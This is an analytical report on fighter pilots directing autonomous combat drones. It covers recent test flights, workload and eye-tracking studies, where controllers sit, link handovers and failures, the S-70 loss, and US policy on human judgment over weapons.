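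Some commands leave much more to the drone than others. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) lists four kinds of command that an F-22 pilot sent to an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered General Atomics drone that has stood in for CCAs in tests for more than five years. The table shows how the pilot and the drone probably divide the decisions, judging from the nature of each command.

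| Command | The pilot decides | The drone's software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust waypoints | Where the drone flies | How to fly from point to point |
| Perform a tactical maneuver | Which maneuver, and when | How to carry it out safely |
| Fly a combat air patrol | Which area to guard | Turns, timing and use of sensors |
| Engage a simulated threat | Which threat to deal with | The approach |

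A pilot who adjusts waypoints still chooses the drone's route and has to change it again whenever the situation changes, so this hardly counts as stating an intent. A patrol order can last much longer without attention, but it gives the pilot less idea of where the drone will be in two minutes, which matters if the pilot plans to fly through the same airspace.

So far, pilots have mostly given these commands on a tablet. A tablet is quick to add to an old fighter, but the pilot has to look away from the fighter's displays to use it. John Clark, then head of Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works development division, said in 2024 that a tablet may be the fastest way to begin experimenting but may not be "the end state." According to TWZ, his team was also working on options that need no tablet.

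Michael Atwood of General Atomics, describing his own experience in a jet, said "it was really hard to fly the airplane, let alone the weapon system," while also keeping track of another aircraft. His company sells the drones, so it has little reason to exaggerate how hard they are to direct. In an earlier Skunk Works test, the drone controls were in the back seat of an L-39 training jet. That kind of test can show that a touchscreen works in the air, but it provides little evidence of how well a pilot could use one while also flying.

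### One order, from the cockpit to the drone and back

Suppose an F-22 pilot wants a drone to guard an area to the north. With equipment like that in the first F-22 test, the order would travel roughly as follows:

1. The pilot selects the drone and the patrol on the tablet.
2. The order passes through GRACE, a computer module that lets the F-22 run new programs from outside its original software.
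3. A radio in the fighter sends the order over a tactical data link to a matching radio in the drone.
4. Mission software on the drone turns the order into a route, a speed and a plan for its sensors.
5. Flight software moves the drone's controls to follow that plan.
6. The drone sends information back over the link, and the pilot checks on the display that the patrol has begun.

The companies have described the equipment but have not published what the F-22 pilot's tablet showed, so it is hard to know how much the pilot could tell about the drone at a glance.

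The pilot does not see the drone's control movements and does not need to, but not knowing the reasons for its decisions is a greater problem. A human wingman who turned west to avoid a radar could explain the turn over the radio. When a drone makes the same turn, the pilot may see only a bend in its track on the map.

The pilot may also not know whether the drone can carry out an order it has received. The drone could acknowledge the patrol order without having enough fuel to stay in the area. A position on the map that was correct when sent can mislead the pilot if it is several seconds old, because two jets flying toward each other close the distance quickly.

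One proposed remedy is a debriefing after the flight. A speaker quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* wanted to ask a large language model what the drone's software had done at a particular time and why. Maj. Trent McMullen, a test pilot whose work is described below, also thinks trust will depend on questioning the software after missions, as pilots question each other. This could teach pilots what to expect on the next flight, but it would not help them during the current one. An explanation from a separate language model may also sound convincing without matching what caused the software's decision.

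The software may also differ from one drone to the next, because the Air Force buys mission software separately from the aircraft and has two suppliers for it. In a February 2026 flight, a Fury switched in the air from Hivemind, made by the defense company Shield AI, to Anduril's own mission software, and ran the same set of tests with each. Gavin presented this as proof that several suppliers' programs can work on one aircraft. But two drones that look the same to the pilot could then carry out the same order in different ways. The Air Force would have to either make the programs behave alike from the pilot's point of view or show the pilot which one is in control.

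### The test flights of 2025 and 2026

The public record of one pilot directing a combat drone is short. The Eglin trials are in the table for comparison.

| Date | Crewed aircraft | Drones | Drones one pilot directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | F-22 | MQ-20 | 1 |
| February 2026 (reported) | F-22 | MQ-20 | 1 |
| June 2026 (reported) | F-35 | MQ-20 | Apparently 1 |
| October 2026 | F-22 | YFQ-44A | 1 |
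| November 2026 (reported) | Unclear | Several CCAs | Unclear |
| Eglin trials | F-16C and F-15E | XQ-58A | 2, according to the Air Force |

General Atomics paid for the first flight, with Lockheed Martin and the radio maker L3Harris as partners. It took place over the Nevada Test and Training Range on October 17, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit*, though The Aviationist gives October 21. The companies called the mission hypothetical and released few details. Lockheed Martin (2025) described the flight as a step toward single-seat aircraft that command drones "with simple and intuitive interfaces," but the companies published nothing showing how easy the pilot found the interface to use.

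The pilot gave the four kinds of command during the second F-22 flight, over California. General Atomics said the drone also used its own sensors to make independent decisions. If so, the pilot had to keep track of an aircraft that was reacting partly to things the pilot may not have detected.

The F-35 demonstration used the same tablet system, Bashi, and a data link that reaches beyond the line of sight. It took place at Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to Singsit (2026), *Autonodyne’s Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo*. "Remote command" does not necessarily mean that a pilot sent the orders while flying an F-35, so the demonstration is good evidence for the link and the tablet but weaker evidence about work in the cockpit.

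Over the summer of 2026, crewed fighters flew beside both CCA models for the first time. The fighters did not control the drones on those flights (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). Photographs of an F-35 in formation with a Fury can easily give the impression that the fighter is controlling the drone.

An F-22 pilot first directed an actual CCA in early October. The F-22 and a single YFQ-44A took off from Edwards and met in the air. The pilot sent the drone an updated mission plan, and its software carried out maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. The word "updated" suggests that the drone took off with a plan and the pilot only had to change it. Changing a plan takes much less work than composing one in the cockpit, but the OFFSET swarm commanders had no real way to change theirs.

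Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that in November Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several CCAs in formation and carried out tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range. This could matter more for the pilot's workload than any of the earlier flights, because if the drones can keep formation and divide up the work among themselves, the pilot may be able to give one order to the group. But the demonstration doesn't show that one pilot can supervise such a formation.

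No workload measurements appear to be public for any of these demonstrations. The demonstrations show that a pilot can send an order from a fighter to a drone and that the drone can act on it. To measure how much directing a drone adds to the pilot's workload, researchers would have to compare the same mission with and without the drone, as the Army did for its Apache gunners, and then add a second drone.

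### The Eglin trials

At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, the Air Force did set out to study the pilot. Eglin has two XQ-58A Valkyries, experimental jet drones similar in size and layout to a CCA. McMullen, a member of the test squadron there, described its work at the 2026 conference. The squadron began with basic navigation and safety checks, then moved on to one-against-one interceptions beyond visual range. The software for these interceptions ranged from scripted rules to deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In the most recent stage, an F-15E and an F-16 worked with the two Valkyries in a two-against-two fight.

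The main purpose of that last stage was to understand one pilot's workload and situation awareness while managing their own aircraft and several autonomous ones. The squadron came away with recommendations for the pilot's interface, including how best to show the software's status and intent.

Status and intent displays give the pilot different information. Suppose a drone is flying toward an enemy aircraft. A status display might read "intercepting," which confirms that the drone has accepted the order. An intent display might add that the drone will turn away in 20 seconds if the enemy does not change course, so the pilot knows what to expect (level 3 awareness) and will not mistake the turn for a fault. It is difficult to show this for several drones without covering the tactical map in labels. McMullen's public account includes neither the layouts the squadron recommended nor the pilots'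 scores.

The Air Force has published a more positive account of testing at Eglin. *Valkyrie test missions advance AF human-machine teaming* describes pilots managing the drones in simulated combat. A 2025 Air Force release adds that the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E "each controlled two" Valkyries and that the flight reduced workload and improved awareness. This may or may not be the exercise McMullen described. If Eglin had only its two Valkyries at the time, the pilots must have taken turns or shared them.

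The claim that workload fell is hard to interpret without a baseline. A pilot with two drones has more to supervise than a pilot with none, so the comparison was probably with something else, such as steering the drones by hand or doing the drones' share of the fighting alone. Only the comparison with steering by hand would support a conclusion about the interface.

The F-15E has a second crew member in the back seat, who can take over sensors, radio calls or possibly the drones. The F-16C in the test normally carries only a pilot, so its pilot's experience is the better guide to the F-22, which also has a single seat. It would help if the Air Force reported results for the F-15E and F-16C separately, because a combined result would hide this difference.

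McMullen said the hardest part was connecting the software to older hardware and data links, not creating it. The Army had similar trouble connecting its Apaches to drones in 2019. An interface may look much better when tested on a reliable link than when data arrives late or not at all.

### Timing a pilot's glances

The most detailed public measurements of one pilot directing up to seven combat drones come from a ground simulator in Germany. Shillig and colleagues tested five professional military helicopter pilots, who averaged 2,265 flight hours, in the simulator's single-seat attack helicopter cockpit. The pilots did not have to fly. They read instructions on a screen to their right, such as an order for the drone White to attack target V9, and assigned each task on a map in the center.

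Each pilot started with one drone and ended with seven. The pilot had to assign 44 tasks and respond to eight instructions to look at a particular drone. The researchers replayed the eye-tracking recordings at a tenth of normal speed and timed how long the pilot's eyes took to move from the instruction to the right drone.

| Drones | Responses | Median time | Average time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
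| 2 | 16 | 0.48 s | 0.74 s | 0.66 s |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 s | 0.83 s | 0.23 s |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 s | 0.68 s | 0.40 s |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 s | 1.00 s | 0.75 s |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 s | 0.96 s | 0.71 s |

Shillig and colleagues had expected pilots to keep track of five to seven drones. Pilots responded more slowly with three drones, so the researchers conclude that the real capacity is well below that range and that awareness of position already suffers with more than two.

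The data do not support such a definite limit. None of the differences between group sizes was statistically significant. The figure for three drones comes from seven responses, and the median with four drones was almost as low as with two. The researchers attribute a few very slow responses with two drones to too little training, and argue that the increase from two to three would be significant without those responses. They may be right, but they would need a new test with better-trained pilots to show it.

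Practice could also have hidden a real effect. Because the number of drones only went up, the pilots had the most experience with the display when they had the most drones. Some might have done worse with seven drones if they had started with seven.

The paths of the pilots' eyes are more interesting than the times. Shillig and colleagues describe three patterns:

- When the pilot knew where the drone was, the eyes jumped close to it almost at once, usually within a tenth of a second.
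- When the pilot had confused two drones, the eyes went to the wrong one first and then straight to the right one. The wrong one was often the drone the pilot had just been using.
- When awareness was worse, the jumps became less accurate and the pilot had to search.

In one recorded search, the pilot looked at two targets and a navigation point before finding the drone White. The search took about half a second, close to the median with two drones. The response would have looked normal in a test that recorded only the time, even though the pilot did not know where the drone was.

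A quarter of a second makes little difference by itself, but confusing two drones is more dangerous, since a pilot who has just dealt with one drone could send it an order meant for another. A display could reduce this risk by highlighting the selected drone on the map and repeating its name beside the order before the pilot sends it. The researchers suggest that drones could announce by voice when they reach their destination. In a fighter, those announcements would compete with the radio, so they may work best if limited to a few important events.

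These results are probably optimistic for fighter pilots, because the pilots in the tests sat still, were not under fire, and had no aircraft of their own to fly.

### Two drones or eight

The Air Force has said that one fighter can direct more drones than it first thought. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* collects the competing numbers, which do not all rest on the same kind of evidence:

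| Who | Drones per fighter | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force leaders since 2022 | 2 to 5, with 2 the most likely | Planning |
| Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank (2022) | 6 or 7 | Recommendation in a paper |
| Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, Air Force (January 2025) | More than expected; the number is classified | Tests and simulations |
| Jim Taiclet, chief executive of Lockheed Martin (January 2025) | Up to 8 from an F-35 | A capability the company says it showed the Air Force secretary |

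Kunkel, who was in charge of planning what aircraft the Air Force will need, said that the drones also needed less advanced software than expected. He said "simple autonomy" with a little AI had reduced pilots' workload enough for them to use the drones effectively. This is plausible, because a drone that follows a few fixed rules is easier to predict than one that has learned its own tactics, so the pilot has less reason to keep checking it. But a simple drone will more often meet situations its rules do not cover and then need the pilot's help.

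His statement may well be true, but nobody outside the program can check it. Pilots could manage many drones in a simulation if the enemy were predictable or if drone failures had no consequences for the pilot. It also matters whether the pilots who managed large groups were average or unusually good.

Taiclet said that an F-35 can control up to eight drones, but this may mean only that its computers and radios can send orders to that many. Its pilot might be able to closely follow only two. Similarly, the operators studied by Porat and colleagues could monitor far more drones than they could actively use. Lockheed Martin makes the F-35, so it benefits if buyers see the jet as a command post for a large group of drones.

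The most drones a pilot has directed in a publicly reported flight test is two, in the Air Force's tests at Eglin. All the F-22 flights had one. Higher numbers could still be right, because the Air Force could be keeping better results secret and test programs normally begin with one drone. But anyone who uses public evidence to plan for eight drones per pilot is relying on a company's statement.

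### Supervising drones under fire

Critics worry most about what happens when the pilot has to fight. TWZ notes that single-seat pilots already have substantial workloads on real missions, and that both Lockheed Martin and General Atomics have questioned whether tablets will suit these pilots in the long run. 曾's report on the October flight also describes workload in a single-seat cockpit as a major concern.

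In the earlier fan-out example, each drone needed 20 seconds of attention in every 140, or about 14 percent of the operator's time. A fighter pilot whose own jet takes up half of the time has only 20 percent left before reaching the 70 percent limit on how busy an operator should be, which is enough for one drone. To direct eight, the pilot could give each no more than 2.5 percent, or one 20-second interaction about every 13 minutes.

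On a quiet patrol, a drone might easily go that long without help. In combat, a single enemy missile can change what every drone should be doing, just when flying the jet takes nearly all of the pilot's attention. Several of the Army's Apache crew members wrote that they could not handle a drone while evading fire, even though the Apache has a crew of two.

With group orders, a pilot could direct all the drones in one interaction. The pilot might tell the whole formation to pull back, much as a Wing pilot can pause every delivery at once. This would be fast, but it would also withdraw the one drone that was protecting the fighter. To keep that drone in place, the pilot would have to find it on the display and give it a separate order when there is little time to spare.

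Designers can avoid part of this by deciding in advance what each drone does when the pilot is silent. For example, a drone on patrol could finish its route and return to a holding area, and one escorting the fighter could stay with it through a hard turn. The pilot would have to learn these rules in training, because even a sensible default could cause a collision if it surprised the pilot. Drones that need permission to shoot, as they did at Eglin even in simulated fights, present a harder problem because a pilot who is dodging a missile may not answer the request.

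A useful test would put the pilot under attack and measure how long each drone waits for a decision and how often the pilot sends an order to the wrong one. The Air Force's first chance to try this on a large scale is Emerald Flag, an exercise planned for December 2026. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) describes it as a new opportunity to see how CCAs work with crewed aircraft. Even if the Air Force keeps the number of drones per fighter secret, it could publish how much pilots' workload rose with each added drone.

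## Where the controller sits, and what happens when the link fails

A fighter pilot who is dodging a missile might want someone else to control the drones. That person could sit in the back seat of the same fighter, in a larger command aircraft farther from the fighting, or in a center on the ground. Even with identical drones, the operator's view of the battle, duties and radio link would depend on the location.

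| Position | Picture available | Attention free for the drones | Link | Danger to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-seat fighter | Detailed nearby, narrow beyond that | Whatever flying and fighting leave over | Direct radio, almost no delay | Highest |
| Two-seat fighter | The same | Potentially most of the second person's time | The same | The same, for two people |
| Command aircraft | Radar view of a wide area | The drones can be one operator's main job | Direct radio with a long reach | Lower, but the aircraft is a valuable target |
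| Ground center | Widest, as long as reports keep arriving | The drones can be the main job, with colleagues to help | Usually satellites or relays, with more delay | Lowest |

Nobody appears to have published a test comparing all four positions with the same drones and mission. The table therefore shows what the equipment and the operator's other duties should allow, not measured performance.

### One seat or two

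Single-seat pilots, such as the F-22 pilot who directed a CCA in October 2026, are close to the drones and face the same threats, so they can react without waiting for anyone's report, but their attention is limited. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports a December warning from Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official. Cropsey said that operators in general already face an overwhelming mental load, and that connecting all the sensors risks "drowning people in the data." He wants the pilot's decisions to be as simple as using a phone, however complex the system behind them.

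Adding a second crew member is another way to provide the attention that supervising drones requires. Boeing has promoted the back seat of its two-seat F-15EX fighter for this job. In Defense One's *Boeing might put a drone operator in the F-15EX's back seat* (2024), test pilot Matt Giese said that a person there could have a role in directing drones as missions became more complicated. FlightGlobal reports that Brian Hartwig, a Boeing executive and former Navy fighter pilot, made a similar case at the Dubai air show. He said the rear seat's large display would be especially useful while autonomy is still immature. His argument is sensible, because drones that need more help take up more of somebody's time, but it also suggests that the second seat will matter less as the software improves.

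The U.S. Air Force has not planned to use the seat this way. According to DOT&E's *F-15EX*, the service intended to fly the aircraft with a single pilot for the near term. An opinion piece in TWZ calls this a missed opportunity and points out that China's air force favors fighters with more than one seat for data-heavy combat. An F-15EX flew with an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a jet-powered combat drone that Boeing developed in Australia, during a 2026 exercise over the Philippine Sea, but D'Urso (2026), in *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*, found it unclear whether the crew controlled the drone. The best public evidence on sharing the work between two people is still the Army's Apache trials, in which a second person gave the crew capacity to handle the drone, but most pilots reported coordinating more.

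### How far the link reaches, and how late it is

A command aircraft has an advantage over a ground antenna because of its height. Direct data links need a nearly straight path, so the curve of the earth limits them. A standard approximation for the maximum range is:

d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is the distance in kilometers, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in meters. A ground antenna 20 m high can reach a drone flying at 300 m from about 90 km away. A command aircraft at 9,000 m can reach the same drone from about 460 km, if the radios are powerful enough and no mountain is in the way.

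A ground center can get around this limit with satellites, but the signal takes longer. Many communication satellites orbit about 36,000 km above the equator, so an order sent through one travels at least 72,000 km up and back down, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. The drone's reply takes as long, so the operator waits at least about half a second to see the result. Processing can bring the total to two seconds or more. Satellites in low orbits shorten the trip considerably.

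A half-second delay would make it very hard to steer a jet by hand in close formation, but it hardly matters for an order to patrol an area, because the operator takes much longer to decide on the order. Intent-based commands therefore make it more practical for the operator to be far from the aircraft. The delay still matters when the operator has to cancel an order at the last moment.

### A quick reaction or a wider view

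Whether the operator should be near the fighting also depends on the mission. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?*, a 2024 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, contrasts tactical responsiveness, or how quickly the drones can adjust to events around them, with operational effectiveness, or how well they serve the campaign as a whole. It works through three imaginary air campaigns against an equally strong enemy:

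| Mission | Suggested position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking out enemy fighters or attacking air defenses | Cockpit | The threat changes within moments |
| Defending a large area against aircraft and missiles | Command aircraft or ground center | The drones must work with ships and missile batteries |
| Attacking supply lines | Command center | Planners choose most targets in advance |
| Searching for mobile targets and attacking them | Cockpit | Nobody knows beforehand where the targets are |
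| Supporting troops in contact with the enemy | A specialist on the ground with the troops | That person can follow the ground battle |

In one example, two F-35s, each with four drones, meet more enemy aircraft than expected. The flight leader orders the drones to jam and harass the enemy while the crewed fighters pull back. An order from a distant center might come too late. In another example, a command post learns that enemy fighters are approaching a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. It sends the F-35s' drones to protect that aircraft and leaves the F-35s to continue at greater risk. The F-35 pilots could not have made that choice because they did not know about the other threat.

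The second example also shows a danger in letting a center take drones from a pilot. A pilot who counts on a drone for protection needs to know immediately that it is leaving, and perhaps needs a chance to object.

CSIS argues persuasively that no single position suits every mission. But its scenarios assume that each side's support from space and computer networks survives heavy attacks. That favors the ground center, which depends most on long-distance links. If the enemy could cut those links, the center's wide view would be of little use to the drones, and the cockpit would look better even for planned attacks.

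### Two Ghost Bats and an E-7A

Australia has tested control from a command aircraft. The Australian Department of Defence's *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone* (2025) describes a trial at Woomera, a test range in South Australia. One operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar aircraft the size of a small airliner, took control of two Ghost Bat drones in flight and used them in a mission against an airborne target. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bats Controlled From E-7 Wedgetail In Loyal Wingman Test* adds that a third, simulated drone also took part. The operator therefore controlled two real aircraft, or three counting the simulated one.

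The E-7A operator directed no more drones than the Air Force says single pilots directed at Eglin, even though the operator had no aircraft to fly. The trial is probably weak evidence of how many drones one operator could direct, since it was meant to show that the systems could work together. The public accounts do not give the length of the mission, the number of orders or the operator's workload. Boeing called the trial a first step toward building the necessary software and radios into the E-7A, so the operator may have used equipment added for the trial.

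The drones played escorts, flying ahead of crewed aircraft to protect them. TWZ notes that large support aircraft such as the E-7A are often vulnerable. If an enemy shot one down, or forced it to turn off its transmitters and retreat, every drone under its control would lose its operator and the radar picture at the same time. Losing a fighter pilot would leave fewer drones without an operator. An air force that relies on command aircraft therefore needs someone else ready to take over the drones.

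A second trial divided the work between two crewed aircraft. Boeing (2025) describes a December mission in which a Ghost Bat, an E-7A and an F/A-18F Super Hornet, a two-seat fighter, took off from separate places. Once they were airborne, an E-7A operator took "custodianship" of the drone and oversaw its safety and the attack. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the drone, found the target and shared its data with the other two aircraft. The crew closest to the target supplied the detailed picture, while someone farther away with fewer distractions was responsible for the drone. This arrangement makes the person in charge dependent on two links, one to the drone and one to the fighter.

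### One flight, several operators

An air force can control a drone from different positions during a single flight. In *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a 2026 U.S. Air Force slide deck, control depends on the operator's role. Maintenance crews launch the drone. Air traffic control or the drone's own software, under monitoring, directs it, presumably around the airfield. Several kinds of aircraft or ground station can give it tactical orders during the mission, and command centers track the whole force worldwide. The slides describe the drones as "battle managed" in teams rather than "flown."

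Australia's plan is similar. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) says that two people in a ground station operate the Ghost Bat, one handling launch and recovery and the other handling the mission. It says that crewed aircraft can also control the drone. In the typical mission Boeing describes, the launch operator watches the takeoff and then hands the drone to a crewed aircraft.

Dividing the work by role means that a pilot does not need to know how to land a drone, and a maintenance crew does not need to know air combat tactics. But every change of role requires a handover. Handovers may soon become more common, because the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want to exchange control of each other's drones during operations, according to Trevithick. The five levels of interoperability that helicopter crews use would not be enough to manage these exchanges, because they define what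 a crew can command but not who else can command the same drone at that moment.

### A handover, step by step

Neither air force appears to have published a detailed procedure for its combat drones. A safe handover from a ground operator to an operator in an E-7A would need roughly these steps:

1. The ground operator offers the drone, identifies it by a unique name or number, and specifies whether the offer covers its route, its sensors or everything.
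2. The ground operator passes on its position, fuel, faults and current orders, and what it will do if the link fails.
3. The E-7A operator checks that data is arriving from the right drone and that the drone recognizes the E-7A as an authorized station.
4. The E-7A operator accepts.
5. The drone's software changes the station whose orders it follows, and reports the change to both operators.
6. The E-7A operator sends a harmless order, such as a small change of heading, and sees the drone carry it out. Only then does the ground operator stop watching.

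Both operators can believe they are in charge if the drone switches to the E-7A's control but its report never reaches the ground. The ground operator then thinks the offer is still open and sends another order. This only causes confusion if the software rejects the order, but if it accepts orders from both stations, the drone may follow whichever came last.

The opposite mistake is worse in some ways, because nobody is watching the drone. The ground operator says "you have it" and turns to the next launch, but the E-7A operator does not hear the message or thinks it refers to another drone. The Apache gunner who never took control of a drone despite having permission to fly it made a related mistake, but the ground operator was still flying that drone.

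More confirmations help but cannot remove the problem. If any message may get lost, the person who sends the last one never knows whether it arrived, and adding a reply only makes the reply the last message. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem. Designers can limit the damage by treating the drone's own record of who is in control as authoritative and allowing only one station to have control at a time. They can also return control to the previous operator if the new one sends nothing within a set time, though this works only if the previous operator is still listening.

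The two stations' controls must also match. In April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after the pilot's console locked up and the pilot switched control to the console beside it. According to the NTSB, a lever on the second console was in a position that shut off the engine's fuel once that console took over. The pilot had not followed the checklist, which required matching the levers first, so the handover sent an unintended command even though it was clear who was in charge.

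### What happens after the link fails

An operator may first notice a lost link when the numbers on the screen stop changing. If the display leaves the drone's symbol at its last position without showing how old that position is, the operator may not realize for some time that anything is wrong.

Software on the drone typically measures the time since the last valid signal. After a set limit, it starts a plan that the crew loaded earlier. The drone may circle and wait, climb to regain a clear radio path, fly to a meeting point, go home, or continue its task. Each choice can be dangerous in combat. A circling drone is an easier target, and a climbing one is easier for radar to detect. A drone that goes home leaves the fighter it was protecting, while one that continues may carry out an order its operator would have canceled.

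A link can also fail in only one direction. If the drone can receive but not send, the operator's screen freezes, but the onboard software still gets valid signals, so nothing triggers the lost-link plan. If the drone can send but not receive, the operator sees a normal picture, but commands do not reach the drone. An operator who has lost the picture should therefore not assume that the drone has started its lost-link plan.

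Suppose a drone is flying at 900 km/h, or 15 km a minute, when its last position report arrives. If it keeps that speed and might turn in any direction, the area where it could be grows with the square of the elapsed time:

| Time since last contact | Farthest distance from last position | Area where the drone could be |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.5 km | 0.8 km² |
| 30 seconds | 7.5 km | 177 km² |
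| 2 minutes | 30 km | 2,827 km² |
| 10 minutes | 150 km | 70,686 km² |

A drone position that is two seconds old is accurate enough for sending the drone to another area, but not for keeping it clear of a nearby aircraft. After ten minutes without an update, the drone could be anywhere in an area about the size of Ireland.

A predictable lost-link plan lets the operator estimate the drone's position for much longer after the link fails. If the drone circles for one minute and then flies straight to a meeting point 90 km away, it should arrive seven minutes after the failure. Other crews can avoid that route and look for the drone when it is due. If it does not appear, the operator learns that it has crashed, failed to follow the plan or never detected that the link was lost.

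Other information goes out of date at different rates. A drone with 40 minutes of fuel at last contact should have about 30 minutes left ten minutes later, unless it has sped up or is leaking fuel. The last report on a damaged engine may be useless within a minute. The drone's information about its operators also goes out of date, because the fighter it was escorting may have turned back and the planned meeting point may now be under attack.

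Where the operator sits affects how well they can fill these gaps. A fighter pilot may see a nearby drone through the canopy, and an E-7A crew may be able to track it on radar even if it transmits nothing, although a stealthy design makes that harder. An operator in a ground center has to rely on other people's reports.

### The loss of Russia's S-70

On October 5, 2024, Russia lost an S-70 Okhotnik, a stealthy jet drone that weighs about 20 tons, near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine. Russia had designed it to work with the Su-57, its most advanced fighter. The Aviationist's *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (2024) describes videos of two vapor trails, one behind the other, in which a streak of smoke leaves the rear aircraft and hits the one in front.

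Early accounts differed even about what had fallen. ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east* carried a statement from Ukrainian forces that they had shot down a Russian fighter plane. Pictures of the wreckage then showed that it was an S-70. The other claims do not all have the same support:

| Claim | Evidence | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| The lost aircraft was an S-70 | Photographs of the wreckage | Established |
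| Another aircraft shot it down | Videos of the smoke trail and the flash | Very likely |
| The other aircraft was a Russian Su-57 | Most reports agree, and a Telegram channel close to Russian aircrews mentioned an Su-57 escort | Likely, but the video does not show the type clearly |
| Russia had lost control of the drone | Unverified Telegram posts and analysts' reasoning | Inferred |
| Ukrainian jamming or a technical fault was the cause | Analysts' suggestions and unconfirmed reports | Unknown |

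Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, a report for the defense publisher Janes, warned that the footage was not enough to positively identify the shooter as an Su-57. According to the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*, neither government had commented officially, and analysts thought Russia had most likely lost control of the drone, possibly because of jamming. RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024), a commentary from later that month, treats the loss of control as a fact. Loss of control is the best explanation, since Russia had little other reason to destroy one of its few prototypes, but it remains an inference from where the drone was flying and who seems to have shot at it.

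Even if the inference is right, "lost control" could mean several things. If the link was lost, the software should have followed its preset plan, which would have been a very bad plan if it led deeper into Ukrainian airspace. If the flight controls were damaged, the aircraft could have been unable to turn even with a perfect link. If satellite navigation was jammed, the drone could have tried to go home and flown in the wrong direction. The videos don't show which of these failures occurred.

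Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s S-70 Okhotnik crash casts doubt on Russian claims* cites an unconfirmed account in which a malfunction cut the drone's contact with its ground operator. In that account, the S-70 and an Su-57 had taken off together from Akhtubinsk, about 600 km from the front. By the range formula, a 20 m antenna at the base could reach a drone flying at 12,000 m out to about 470 km, short of the front, so the operator would have needed a satellite, a relay or a closer station. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an aviation expert in Kyiv, suggested to the BBC that the Su-57 may have been relaying the signal from a ground base. This is plausible, but there is no public evidence for it.

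If these accounts are right, the Su-57 pilot could see that the drone was flying the wrong way but had almost no way to correct it, because Russia planned to give Su-57 pilots control of the S-70 only at a later stage. A short-range backup radio with a few simple orders, such as "turn back" or "end the flight," would give an escorting pilot something to try before firing a missile. It would help if the long-distance link failed, but not if the flight controls were damaged. Shooting down the drone also didn't keep it out of enemy hands, because it came down about 20 km from the front line and Ukrainian investigators quickly reached the wreckage.

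## Approving weapons for several aircraft at once

Whoever shot down the S-70 had one target and probably knew exactly what it was, but a fighter pilot directing several armed CCAs may have to judge several unfamiliar targets at once, mostly from a display.

### What the operator has to know

An operator who approves an attack needs to know four things:

- What the target is. Armed forces use IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. An answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence proves little, because the equipment may have failed.
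- Who is near it. A friendly fighter may be close enough for the missile to home in on it instead, or an airliner may be flying beyond the target.
- Whether the order is still valid. The enemy may have turned for home, or another drone may already have hit the target.
- Whether the attack can be called off. Many missiles cannot be recalled after launch, so the last chance to cancel comes earlier, and a slow link brings it earlier still.

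A drone's request to fire may leave out much of what the operator needs to know. The drone's sensors can help identify the target, but news that a friendly aircraft has entered the area, or that headquarters has changed its orders, usually comes from someone else.

Several sources can also agree and still be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported enemy movement. He authorized them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The reports may not have been fully independent, since soldiers who expect to see the enemy are more likely to think they do. Similarly, if three drones take a target's identity from the same radar track, their agreement adds no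 evidence.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on these decisions is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose current public version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that weapons with autonomous functions must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but the directive does not define "appropriate."

It sorts weapons by who selects the target. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, relates these categories to the more familiar terms "in the loop" and "on the loop":

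| Category | Who selects the target | Familiar term | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | In the loop | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | On the loop | Required, except for certain defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Out of the loop | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against equipment |

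In a senior review, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

A weapon can still count as semi-autonomous if the operator selects a "specific target group," such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, instead of each target individually. A type of aircraft does not qualify as such a group. A pilot who tells three drones to attack the four fighters approaching from the north has therefore selected the targets, but telling them to attack any fighter of that model would leave the selection to the drones.

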